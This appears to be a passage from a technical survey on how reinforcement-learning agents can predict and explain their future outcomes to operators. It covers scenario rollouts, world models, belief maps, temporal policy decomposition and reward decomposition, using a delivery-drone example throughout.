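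When the environment is random, the method can follow the most probable next state at each step, which produces a single path for each policy. This keeps the explanation short but, like the single line on a predictor display, leaves out less likely outcomes. For the delivery drone, it would leave out the headwinds. An operator who asked "Why not charge first?" would see that both paths end in a delivery, with the charging path taking three steps longer, and conclude that charging wastes time.

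A single path also becomes less representative as it gets longer. Four calm legs in a row have a probability of 0.66, but 20 have a probability of only 0.12. Taking the most likely step each time may not produce the most likely path. Suppose one next state has a probability of 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely results, while another has a probability of 0.4 and leads to one certain result. Each path through the first state has a probability of 0.06, while the path through the second has a probability of 0.4. The alternative, as van der Waa and colleagues mention, is to construct the full chain of possible states, which takes more computation and leaves more to explain.

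They also surveyed 82 people, who compared pairs of example explanations for the grid and chose the one that better helped them understand the agent. Participants tended to prefer explanations of the policy to explanations of a single action, and explanations with ample information to those with little. But the best next move in this grid was usually obvious, so an explanation of it may have seemed trivial. The survey measured only preference, and participants did not have to predict what the agent would do.

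### Best, worst and most probable futures

Showing several futures avoids part of this problem. Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, answer the question "What is likely to happen from here?" with three scenarios, each a sequence of states and actions over the next k steps. The best case ends with the highest reward and the worst case with the lowest. The most probable scenario has the largest product of policy and transition probabilities.

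Finding these scenarios exactly is hard. The proof uses an environment that moves an agent around a network while the agent does nothing. The reward is the number of links missing between the points visited. It reaches its worst value, zero, only if the network contains k + 1 points, including the starting point, that all link to one another. An algorithm that always found the worst case would therefore also find such groups, which is a standard hard problem in computer science (W[1]-hard).

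The practical method treats the environment as a second agent. A hostile environment learns to choose the transitions that are worst for the original agent, and a favourable environment learns to choose the best ones. Both learn by the same kind of trial and error as the original agent. After this training, each scenario takes only k steps to produce.

Saulières and colleagues checked the approximations by comparing them with 10,000 random rollouts from the same starting state. A score of 1 for the hostile scenario means that no random rollout ended worse, and a score of 1 for the favourable scenario means that none ended better.

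| Task | Starting points | Favourable score (average) | Hostile score (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a slippery frozen lake, 4 × 4 grid | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, 8 × 8 grid | 20 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Four drones covering a windy area with trees | 30 | 0.919 | 0.936 |

In one drone example, the hostile wind made two of the four drones crash, while the favourable wind brought all four into perfect positions within five steps. The method can also help developers find faults. On a map where a careful agent could avoid every hole, the hostile environment learned nothing because the agent's behaviour never allowed it to do harm.

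In the most probable scenario in the drone task, the wind blows right at every step, because right is the most likely direction each time, with probability 0.4. For a drone that moves six times, the probability of this scenario is only 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%, and the actual wind would almost certainly vary.

The three scenarios don't show how likely the worst case is. An operator who saw the delivery drone arrive in two of them and go down in the third could not tell whether the risk was 5% or 50%. The formal definition of a scenario also lets a designer leave out transitions that are much less likely than the most likely one. For the drone, a headwind is about 0.11 times as likely as calm air. If the designer set the cutoff at 0.2, the scenarios would leave out every headwind and the "worst case" would be a safe delivery, even though 34% of flights meet at least one headwind.

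An approximate worst case can also be too mild. The hostile environment learns mainly about states that the agent's policy usually visits, so its scenarios are less reliable in unusual situations, where an operator may need them most.

### Simulating the agent's own decisions

A projection can fail because it misrepresents how the agent makes choices. Hübner, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents*, avoid this by running a copy of the agent in a simulated environment. The paper's BDI (belief, desire and intention) agents choose among plans that a developer wrote in advance and ranked by preference. The copy runs the same decision code as the original, so nobody has to build a separate model of the agent.

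One of their agents crosses a grid by always moving to the neighbouring cell nearest its destination. When it meets a wall, it steps right, then left, then right again, and never gets past. The copy does the same in simulation. The original agent checks the simulated history for problems the developer defined, such as a missed deadline, a forbidden state or a return to a state already visited. It detects the loop before it moves, and can then give up the goal or look for another way to reach it.

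Detecting the loop took 10 simulated states, while finding a way round the wall took between 2,578 and 8,414, depending on the search strategy. Following one known policy requires one simulated step per real step, but the number of possible combinations of actions can grow exponentially with the length of the route. An agent like this therefore needs much less computation to answer "What will happen if you carry on?" than "What else could you do?".

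The copy differs from the original only in that it cannot run simulations of its own. The projection therefore describes what the agent would do without foresight. Once the agent changes its plan to avoid the loop, the projection is out of date. An operator who heard about the loop but not the new plan might intervene unnecessarily.

In an uncertain environment, the simulation follows the most probable next state at each step and multiplies the probabilities. It stops when the product falls below a threshold called the required certainty. With a threshold of 0.7, the delivery drone could predict only three legs ahead, because the probability of four calm legs is 0.66. The rule limits speculation, but it would keep this drone from predicting its own delivery.

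Hübner and colleagues tested different thresholds in a grid where walls appear and disappear. The best overall setting was about 0.3 when the chance of a change per cycle was around 10%, 0.7 when it was around 50%, and 0.9 when it was around 80%. The faster the grid changed, the less it helped to look far ahead, since the walls could change before the agent reached them. In the slowly changing grid, an agent with a threshold of 0.9 crossed in time in only 30% of trials because it spent so long searching for alternatives. They tested only one type of grid, so the general pattern is more likely to hold elsewhere than the particular settings.

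### Errors and the cost of looking further ahead

All of these projections depend on the model. If the true chance of a headwind were 0.15 per leg instead of 0.1, the drone's chance of loss would be 11% rather than 5%. Running more rollouts would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not reveal the error.

Errors can also compound. When a simulator predicts a wrong state, it makes its next prediction from that state, and the rollout may drift further from what would really happen. As a rough guide, if each predicted step has a 95% chance of being right and errors never cancel out, only 36% of 20-step rollouts are right throughout (0.95²⁰). A rollout can get some details wrong and still predict the right outcome, but an operator who asks why that outcome will occur also needs the steps to be right.

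A longer horizon also takes more computation. If each state has b possible next states and no paths merge, there are b^H possible futures after H steps. Sampling N rollouts takes N × H simulated steps, and the agent has to repeat the work for every alternative the operator asks about. The answer also has to arrive while it is still useful, so the naval program has to simulate events faster than they would happen.

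### Language models as simulators

Agents that use websites and office software rarely have a ready-made transition model. They could try an action and see what happens, but undo is limited and a single mistake can corrupt a document, as Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computer-Using World Model*. Researchers have therefore trained language models to act as simulators, or world models. The agent proposes several actions, the simulator predicts the page or screen that would follow each one, and the agent carries out the action with the best predicted result.

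Most of a page stays the same after a click, so a simulator can focus on what changes. The simulator in *DynaWeb* (2026) describes in ordinary language what an action will change, then applies those changes to a text version of the current page. Guan and colleagues use a similar description to generate a picture of the next screen in Word, Excel or PowerPoint. An agent asked to add a password to a spreadsheet, for example, can compare the predicted results of clicking "Title" and "Protect Workbook" before it clicks either. These descriptions could also explain the agent's predictions to an operator, but the experiments tested only whether they help agents.

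Training raised the accuracy of these descriptions from 0.60 to 0.69, as scored by another language model on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicted pictures slightly improved the task scores of all four agents tested (GPT-4o's rose from 0.456 to 0.472). Giving agents both the picture and the description often made them do worse, and two of the four did worse than with no prediction. Guan and colleagues suggest that the two predictions may have contradicted each other, or that their errors may have added up.

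*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) describes a simulator trained instead to tell the results of competing actions apart. A judge model reads the simulator's prediction and picks the real next page from two candidates, one of which is the result of a different action. The judge chose correctly 80.8% of the time with this simulator, compared with 74.5% and 70.2% with two earlier web simulators. Guessing would give 50%. If the judge guesses whenever a prediction doesn't help, about 62% of this simulator's predictions were informative. With a model trained on the same data to reproduce the full text version of the next page, the judge was correct only 47.8% of the time.

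Better predictions also led to better choices. GPT-4o completed 13.9% of a set of web tasks when it acted directly, 21.8% when it proposed five actions and picked one, and 28.5% when it was also given the predicted result of each action. The comparison isolates the benefit of the predictions, but the success rates don't show what current agents can do, because GPT-4o dates from 2024.

Accuracy over a single step doesn't guarantee an accurate rollout. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had agents complete tasks inside a simulator and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The table gives averages over seven agents for one of the paper's simulators, a small language model trained on recorded interactions.

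| Environment | Next state exactly right | Success when acting in the real environment | Success when replaying simulated actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks in text) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

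WebShop had the lowest ratio, mainly because its search results are so varied. TextWorld had a much higher ratio despite a lower score for exact predictions. That score was lower partly because the test accepted only one description of each state, even when several were correct.

An average can also hide serious overconfidence. One agent, GPT-4o-mini, succeeded in every simulated TextWorld task, so an operator who relied on those simulations would have expected no failures, but its actions worked in only 69% of the replays.

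In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared short and long predictions more directly. Three language models picked the correct next state from two options 77% to 86% of the time. When the models wrote plans for whole tasks, 50% to 65% of the plans matched the correct procedure. This rose to 85% to 95% when the models had a relevant tutorial to read, partly because the correct procedures came from the tutorials.

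They also varied the horizon from one to four steps. For a simulator without tutorials, success on real tasks stopped improving after two steps and then fell. With tutorials, it improved up to about three steps. At least for these models, a longer rollout eventually gave the agent worse information.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a simulator accurate. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) argues that the predicted text need not resemble the real page, as long as the agent makes the same decision it would make in the real environment. In a similar test, Guan and colleagues found that agents chose the same action from a predicted description as from the real screen 56% of the time with one model and 47% with another. Some of the mismatch may come from replacing a picture with text. Matching decisions is a sensible goal for training agents, but it isn't enough for explaining them, because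 a drone could make the right choice based on a false prediction and then give the operator that prediction as its reason.

Each simulated step can require another call to a language model, so an agent that looks three steps ahead for five possible actions may need fifteen predictions before one click. Mei and colleagues reduce the number of calls by generating each rollout in a single pass. Their agent also proposes several actions only when it is unsure, and removes duplicates before simulating the rest. An operator who asks about an action that the agent did not simulate will have to wait for a new rollout.

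## Learning the expected outcomes during training

Many agents learn by trial and error without building a transition model, so they have no model to run forward to predict future states. After training, such an agent has a table or neural network of action values Q(s, a), each a single number that estimates the total future reward after an action. The agent can use these numbers to choose an action, but they are not enough for it to tell an operator what will happen. Researchers have therefore changed the training so that the agent also learns to predict particular outcomes.

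### What a single value leaves out

For the delivery drone, charging first and flying directly with a 6% chance of loss would both have a value of 3. An operator would want to know which of these the drone was about to do, but could not tell from the value.

A value also leaves out when rewards will arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can collect four coins worth 1 point each or a treasure chest worth 4 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the coins have a value of 3.52 and the chest 3.26. Nobody could tell from these numbers that the coins come one at a time and the chest all at once at the end.

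Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that, in general, nobody can recover an agent's expected outcomes from its values after training. Their example has a starting state s₀ and two actions, one leading to s₁ and the other to s₂, with no reward for either. In both s₁ and s₂, one action then ends the task with a reward of 2 and the other ends it with a reward of 1. The best possible total is 2 by either route. A program that tries to work out the agent's expected route from the value of s₀ gets the same input, 2, for an agent that will go through s₁ and for one that will go through s₂, so it must be wrong about one of them. This also rules out training a second model to predict an agent's future from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar values.

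The theorem covers problems with more than one optimal policy and concerns what can be inferred from the values alone. A program that also had a transition model and the agent's tie-breaking rule could still simulate the agent's choices. But Yau and colleagues want to find what they call the agent's intended outcomes, the future states that contributed to its values during training, and a simulation may not show these.

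### Belief maps

Their remedy is to record those states while the agent learns. In Q-learning, a standard training method, the agent updates its value after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward it just received, s′ is the next state, and a* is the action with the highest value there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Yau and colleagues add a second update of the same form, for a table they call the belief map, H:

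H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

H(s, a) is a list of numbers, with one entry for each pair of state and action in the problem. The term 1(s, a) is a list with a 1 in the entry for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. H counts visits instead of adding up rewards as Q does. After training, each entry in H(s, a) estimates how often the agent will visit a given state and take a given action there, with later visits discounted.

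If both tables start with only zeros, the value Q(s, a) always equals the sum of the entries in the map H(s, a), each multiplied by the reward for its state and action. Each update preserves this equality because a visit added to H, multiplied by its reward, equals what the corresponding update adds to Q.

The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action. In blackjack it also depends on the dealer's cards, so Yau and colleagues added separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. The delivery drone would likewise need "delivered" and "down" as states. Its map for the direct route would then have entries of 0.948 for "delivered" and 0.052 for "down". An operator can't see either number in the value of 3.385.

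A belief map can differ from a simulation of the same agent. One blackjack agent learned from a small, fixed set of past games, and its map overstated the chance of going bust after another card. A simulation would have shown that the agent stopped taking cards too early, but the map also showed the mistaken expectation behind this. That helps developers find faults, but it is also a risk for operators, because the map reflects what the agent encountered in training, and conditions may have changed since.

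Yau and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated taxi that collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Early in a trip, the map showed several possible routes on top of one another, which narrowed to a single path as the taxi approached its goal. The visit counts don't record order. If the taxi will cross the same square on the way out and on the way back, both visits go into one entry.

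The map also grows with the square of the number of state-action combinations, so a problem with 1,000 combinations needs a million numbers. A neural network can approximate a larger map, but the map is then no longer guaranteed to agree with the value, and Yau and colleagues warn that the result could misrepresent what an agent intends. They suggest training the map on a few concepts that people use, so that a chess program could explain a move as one that will lead to a pinned knight.

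### Predicting any chosen outcome

An operator seldom needs a count for every state. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, describe a more selective tool, the general value function. It has the same form as an ordinary value function but adds up any chosen quantity in place of reward:

Q_o(s, a) = E[o₀ + γo₁ + γ²o₂ + …]

The symbol E stands for the expected value, or average over possible futures, and o₀, o₁ and so on are the amounts of the chosen outcome at each step. If o is the charge the drone uses on a leg, and γ = 1, then Q_o is the total charge it will use. If o is 1 on the leg where the drone goes down and 0 otherwise, Q_o is the probability of loss. A belief map is in effect a very large set of general value functions, one for each entry. (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same close relationship for successor measures, which estimate the discounted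 probability of reaching a chosen group of states.)

Sutton and colleagues specify each question with four choices: the policy to assume, the amount to add at each step, the condition for stopping, and any final amount to add at the end. They tested this on a wheeled robot. To predict how soon it would reach an obstacle, they assumed a policy of always driving forward, added 1 per step, and stopped when the front proximity sensor passed a threshold. The prediction was therefore a number of steps, each about 30 milliseconds long. They also predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning. This prediction became accurate on carpet, and did so again after the researchers lifted the robot off the ground and later put it on a wooden floor.

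The robot can learn about an assumed policy while following a different one. For example, it can learn about "always drive forward" from the moments when it happens to drive forward while doing something else. Researchers call this off-policy learning, and it lets an agent without a transition model answer "What if?" questions, as long as the agent has sometimes tried the relevant actions.

More recent robots also predict quantities that operators can read and use directly. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes RynnValue, which estimates the number of seconds until a task is complete. In one example, the estimate falls from 12 seconds to 0, dropping by 6 each time the robot puts an object in place. The estimate becomes wrong if the robot's working speed changes.

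### Decisions computed from predicted outcomes

A prediction that an agent learns as a side task may have no influence on what it does. The drone could accurately predict its charge on arrival but choose its route using an unrelated value. If it then cited the predicted charge as its reason for choosing the route, the explanation would be false.

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, close this gap by making the agent compute its decision from the predictions. A designer first chooses features that people understand, such as fuel use or a safe landing. One neural network predicts the future total of each feature after each action. A second network, the combining function C, turns that list of totals, Q_F, into an action value:

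Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

The agent takes the action with the highest value, which makes the definition of its predictions circular, since they describe its own future behaviour and that behaviour depends on them. During training, both networks learn to match targets computed with older copies of themselves. These copies stay fixed for a while so that the targets don't change at every step. Lin and colleagues prove that a version with tables instead of networks converges to the best policy if the features carry enough information and the copies stay fixed for long enough.

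To explain why the agent prefers action a to action b, the method subtracts one list of predictions from the other and gives each difference a weight:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ

Each Δ is the difference in one predicted feature. Suppose the drone's features were deliveries, losses and steps, with weights of 10, −40 and −1. Compared with charging, the direct route would score −0.52 for missed deliveries, −2.09 for losses and +3 for steps saved, for a total lead of 0.385. When C is a neural network, it has no fixed weights, so the method uses the average slope of C along the straight line between the two lists of predictions. With this technique, called integrated gradients, the parts still add up exactly to the difference in value. Lin and colleagues call an explanation "sound" if it has this property.

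On two control tasks, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole on a moving cart, agents with this design finished training with scores statistically indistinguishable from those of standard agents. In Tug of War, a strategy game built in StarCraft II, they did as well or better. Lin and colleagues also checked the predictions against simulations and found that the errors were small by the end of training.

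The explanations helped reveal faults in the agents. When the cart was near the right edge of its track, the agent pushed it left, mainly because of the cart's position. In the mirror-image situation near the left edge, the agent also pushed left, which would take the cart off the track. The explanation showed that this choice depended on the angle of the pole, so the agent had not learned how much the left edge mattered. In Tug of War, an agent lost its bottom base although it had enough money to defend it. Its decision depended mostly on the damage it predicted it would do in the top lane. It had probably never lost to such an attack in training.

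A sound explanation accounts for the agent's preference, even if that preference rests on bad judgement or a wrong prediction. Lin and colleagues left studies with users to future work.

*Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) also builds prediction into the policy, but the policy predicts the agent's own next actions rather than their results. Training rewards the policy both for performing well and for forecasting those actions accurately, so users get a short-term plan with each decision.

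### Choosing where to explore

A robot that enters an unfamiliar building can't learn in advance what lies behind each door. Stein (2021), in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, describes a robot that plans with a few learned predictions about the unseen space. It chooses among openings, each a boundary between space it has seen and space it hasn't. For every opening, a neural network looks at a panoramic image and estimates three numbers:

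- P_S, the probability that the opening leads to the goal
- R_S, the expected travel cost if it does
- R_E, the expected cost of exploring it and turning back if it doesn't

With D as the distance to the opening, the expected cost of trying it is:

Cost = D + P_S · R_S + (1 − P_S)(R_E + cost of the best remaining option)

Suppose a robot is 5 metres from a doorway that has an 80% chance of leading to the goal. If it does, the goal is another 20 metres away; otherwise, exploring the dead end and returning to the doorway takes 10 metres. A corridor certainly leads to the goal, but that route is 34 metres from the robot's present position, or 35 from the doorway. Going to the doorway first takes 5 + 0.8(20) + 0.2(10 + 35) = 30 metres on average, so the robot tries the doorway first.

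If the operator asks why the robot didn't take the corridor, the robot reports how its estimates would have to change for it to do so. In the example, the chance that the doorway leads to the goal would have to be below 64%. To find such changes in a real case, Stein's program adjusts the neural network in small steps until the robot would choose the other option. It limits the adjustment to the most influential estimates, typically four, and uses templates to put the changes into sentences.

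Stein trained the network with nearly the same procedure, in which a program that knew the shortest route supplied the preferred option. The robot would also learn badly from explanations that contained too little information to correct a bad choice. In simulated university buildings, a robot that treated all unseen space as empty travelled 46.7 units on average. One trained through four-part explanations travelled 42.5 units, or 9.1% less, and one trained without the explanation procedure travelled 44.3.

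Stein also applied the change from a single explanation partway through each of the 50 trips where the trained robot did worst compared with the simple one. This succeeded on 37 trips when the program could change only four estimates and on 43 when it could change all of them. With four estimates, the average distance fell from 124 to 94, though the simple robot needed only 85 on the same trips.

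The estimates have plain meanings, but they may not be accurate. Because the network is trained to shorten journeys, it may learn to overestimate the probability of an opening if doing so keeps the robot from missing good routes. An operator who hears "80%" might then take it for a real frequency, even though the number partly reflects what improves the robot's route choices. Stein recognizes that this could mislead people, and did not test the explanations on users.

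### Temporal Policy Decomposition

A general value function can give the drone's total chance of loss, but not when the loss would happen. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) splits the total into separate predictions for each future step. The method uses extra predictors to explain an already trained policy without changing it.

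The basic quantity is the expected future outcome at step h:

O_h(s, a) = E[o(s_h, a_h, s_{h+1}) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, π]

The agent takes action a now and follows its policy π afterwards. O_h is the average amount of outcome o at step h, counting the present step as 0. If o is an event, equal to 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, then O_h is the probability that the event happens at that step. Adding up all the steps, with the usual discount, gives back the general value function:

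Q_o(s, a) = O₀ + γO₁ + γ²O₂ + …

In practice, the explanation has to stop at some horizon H. For outcomes between −1 and 1 and a discount factor γ below 1, the part it omits is at most γ^H/(1 − γ). This bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and a horizon of 30 steps, it is 74 out of a maximum possible total of 100, so the horizon should normally reach the end of the task.

The method doesn't learn each O_h directly. It learns running totals, where Q_n(s, a) is the expected discounted total over the next n steps and Q₀ = 0. After a move from s to s′ with outcome o, it draws the next action a′ from the policy and updates the estimate for each n:

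Q_n(s, a) ← Q_n(s, a) + α[o + γQ_{n−1}(s′, a′) − Q_n(s, a)]

The total for n steps is thus the outcome just observed plus the total for n − 1 steps from the next state. This procedure is called fixed-horizon temporal difference learning. For example, suppose the drone is in state (2, 2), with two legs and 2 units of charge left, and the outcome is loss of the drone. A calm leg takes it to (1, 1), where the chance of loss on the last leg is 0.1. A headwind takes it to (1, 0), where loss is certain. Suppose the current estimate of Q₂ is 0.15 and the learning rate α is 0.1. One flight into a headwind raises the estimate to 0.15 + 0.1(1 − 0.15) = 0.235, and a calm flight after that lowers it to about 0.22. With many flights and a shrinking learning rate, the estimate settles at 0.9(0.1) + 0.1(1) = 0.19.

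To recover a single step, the method subtracts one running total from the next:

O_h(s, a) = [Q_{h+1}(s, a) − Q_h(s, a)] / γ^h

For the drone on its direct route, with γ = 1, the subtraction gives:

| Leg | h | Chance of loss up to the end of this leg (Q_{h+1}) | Chance of loss on this leg (O_h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.0523 | 0.0513 |

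An operator can see from the last column that nearly all the risk is on the final leg. But the running totals are separate estimates, so their errors can add up when one is subtracted from the next. If one total is slightly too high and the next slightly too low, the result could be a negative probability.

Only the next action in the update has to come from the policy, so the agent can also learn what to expect from actions its policy would not choose, as long as it tries them during training. When an operator asks "Why not the other action?", the agent can compare its predictions for that action with those for the action it chose. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the version that stores predictions in a table converges to the correct ones if the agent tries every action in every state repeatedly and the learning rate decreases at a suitable rate.

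They give this as the reason for learning totals, and argue that nobody could learn the individual steps from data collected under a different policy. That seems too strong, because the agents that Towers and colleagues trained in 2024 learn something very similar without subtraction. Each agent's neural network predicts the reward for each of the next 40 steps, and learns its prediction for step h from its own prediction for step h − 1 in the next state. This also works with stored data collected under a different policy. Existing Atari agents needed only retraining, which had little effect on their scores. In Space Invaders, the network predicted rewards 8 or 9 steps apart, and spread the later ones over several steps because their timing was less certain.

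Compared with simulation, these methods produce answers quickly and need no transition model, and they average over all possible futures instead of following one path. But someone has to choose the outcomes before training. If nobody trained a predictor for noise over houses, the drone can't answer questions about it, though it might be able to by running a simulation that includes its position. The predictions for separate steps also don't show which events occur together. A 30% chance of a refuelling stop and a 30% chance of late arrival could refer to the same journeys or to different ones.

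### The taxi experiment

Ruggeri and colleagues tested their method on a version of the taxi problem with fuel and traffic. The taxi has to collect a passenger from a fixed location and drive to a fixed destination. Each attempt to move uses 1 unit of fuel and has a 0.1 chance of failing because of traffic, which leaves the taxi where it was. Each refuelling action adds 2 units, up to a maximum of 20. The rewards are +10 for a pickup, +20 for a drop-off, −1 for each move, and −100 for running out of fuel or attempting an invalid action.

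The researchers first trained a near-optimal policy for 500,000 steps. They then trained a separate predictor for each of six events: drop-off, pickup, refuelling, failure, traffic and an ordinary move. They trained each predictor for 5 million steps with a horizon of 30. Since every event has a fixed reward, the event probabilities also give the expected reward at each step.

Two starting states that differed by a single unit of fuel led to quite different predictions:

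| Fuel at the start | Refuelling | Most likely pickup | Most likely drop-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | Only if traffic delays the taxi early | Steps 4–5 | Steps 9–10 |
| 9 units | Likely, within steps 4–12 | From step 18 | From about step 23 |

The taxi heads straight for the passenger with 10 units of fuel but refuels first with 9. An operator who saw only the first move, or only the value, would be unlikely to guess that the trip with 9 units takes more than twice as long. The predictions for 10 units also include a possible failure at step 10, if traffic stops the taxi three times. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that a designer who found this risk too high could increase the penalty for failure, so that the taxi would also refuel first with 10 units.

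In another state, they compared driving south, which the policy chose, with driving east. Driving south probably leads to a pickup at step 2 and a drop-off at step 7, but the taxi has about a 0.5 probability of running out of fuel at step 6. Driving east leads to a refuelling stop first. The policy still chooses south because the eastern route takes longer and has a comparable risk of running out of fuel later. An operator told only that south has the higher value would have no reason to suspect that the taxi might run out of fuel half the time.

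To measure accuracy, Ruggeri and colleagues calculated the true probabilities from the simulation's known rules. They compared these with the predictions in all states that came up in 10,000 trips, and repeated the process ten times. The table shows averages over the ten repetitions.

| Event | Mean squared error, chosen action | Mean squared error, other actions | Largest error, chosen action | Largest error, other actions |
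|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.00019 | 0.00011 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pickup | 0.00010 | 0.00009 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuelling | 0.00004 | 0.00016 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Failure | 0.000004 | 0.000007 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.00025 | 0.00024 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Move | 0.00049 | 0.00059 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

A mean squared error of 0.0001 corresponds to a typical error of about one percentage point. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable. The average errors support this conclusion for most predictions, but they probably make the method look better than it would to an operator, because most events have almost no chance of happening at most steps, which makes them easy to predict. The largest errors reach 0.78 for actions the policy didn't choose, the ones an operator asks about with "Why not the other action?".

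The errors also tend to be underestimates, because all the estimates start at zero and stay too low when the agent has too little experience of an action. Ruggeri and colleagues found no noticeable overestimates. Low estimates for pickups make the taxi look slower than it is, but low estimates for failures make an action look safer than it is. The method calculates the probability that the trip has already ended by subtracting the probabilities of the six events from one, so any missing risk of failure would be added to that remainder. The charts therefore label it "terminated/unknown".

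Ruggeri and colleagues tested no users. The nearest evidence comes from *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 100 people saw explanations of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man and had to identify which of four goals an agent was pursuing, so guessing would give 25%. With a chart and description of the rewards an agent expected over its next 40 steps, they were right 34.9% of the time. Most of that advantage over guessing came from an agent trained to lose a life quickly, whose expected rewards were negative. For the other three goals, the answers were close to chance. With video clips of what the agent had done in similar situations during training, participants were right 53.0% of the time. A list of likely pickups and refuelling stops might be easier to understand than the reward charts.

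## Choosing which outcomes to mention, and when

A projection usually contains far more information than an operator can use. For example, the taxi predictors of Ruggeri and colleagues give 180 probabilities for a single action, one for each of six events at each of 30 steps. To choose which outcomes to mention, an agent needs a measure of outcome relevance, which is how much a predicted outcome matters to the operator's goals or next decision. Researchers have measured relevance by an outcome's effect on the reward, by whether the agent could reach its goal without it, by how it differs from the result of an alternative, and by whether it would change what the operator does. Different measures can lead an agent to mention different outcomes of the same flight.

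### Splitting the reward by type

An agent that learns a separate value for each type of reward can report which types favoured its choice and which counted against it. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed this as a way to explain actions, after others had used it to speed up learning. The agent keeps one action value Q_c for each reward type c, and these add up to the ordinary value:

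Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

To explain why it prefers action a to action b, the agent finds the difference between the two actions' values for each reward type. Lin and colleagues describe this as a special case of their method, in which the predicted features are the reward types and the combining function has known weights.

The separate values have to describe what the agent will do. An older method, HRA, trains each value as if the agent were maximizing that reward alone. In a grid with gold and a treasure chest, an HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would end the game, while the agent's values for any other move assumed it could still collect both the gold and the treasure. No single policy could collect both, but the agent had learned the value of each prize separately. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this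 by choosing the next action with the highest total value and then updating every Q_c for that same action. They prove that the tabular version converges to the correct values.

Some reward types are not outcomes an operator would recognise. In a simulated moon landing, the agent received small extra rewards during training for approaching the pad and keeping its speed down. Near the ground, where the danger of crashing should matter most, the explanation for firing the engine consisted mainly of speed and distance to the pad. Developers learned from this that the extra rewards were dominating the agent's decisions, but an operator would have learned very little about whether the craft would crash.

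### The minimal sufficient explanation

Some reward functions have more than ten types, so even a list of differences can be too long. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, together with the disadvantages that made those advantages necessary. The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up all the disadvantages of the chosen action. Call the total d.
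2. Add up its advantages, largest first, until the sum exceeds d. The advantages used so far are the positive reasons.
3. Remove the smallest positive reason and call the remaining sum v. Find the fewest disadvantages that add up to more than v. These are the negative reasons.

Suppose an action has advantages of 5, 4 and 1 and disadvantages of 4, 3 and 1. The disadvantages total 8, so d is 8, and the advantages of 5 and 4 exceed it with a total of 9. Removing the advantage of 4 leaves 5, so v is 5, and the disadvantages of 4 and 3 exceed it with a total of 7. The explanation therefore mentions those two advantages and two disadvantages and leaves out both 1s.

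For the delivery drone, the differences are the same as under the method of Lin and colleagues:

| Reward type | Direct route | Detour to charger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | −4 | −7 | +3 |
| Delivery | 9.477 | 10 | −0.523 |
| Risk of losing the drone | −2.092 | 0 | −2.092 |
| Total | 3.385 | 3 | +0.385 |

The disadvantages add up to 2.615. The 3 points gained on delay exceed this, so delay alone is a sufficient reason. Removing delay leaves v at 0. Any disadvantage exceeds that, and the method selects the largest, which is risk. The resulting explanation is that the drone is flying direct because this saves time, despite a higher risk of loss.

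This answer is of little use to an operator whose main concern is losing the drone. If the interface shows only the positive reasons, the operator learns about the time saved but not the risk. The full version includes the risk but not its size. Whenever a single advantage outweighs everything else, v is 0 and the drone mentions the largest disadvantage, however small, so it would give the same answer if the chance of loss were 0.1%.

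The answer also depends on how the drone scores outcomes. An operator who scored a loss at −50 instead of −40 would prefer the charger. A minimal sufficient explanation justifies the agent's preference by the agent's own standards, so operators who want to apply theirs need to know the chance of loss and the length of the delay in ordinary units.

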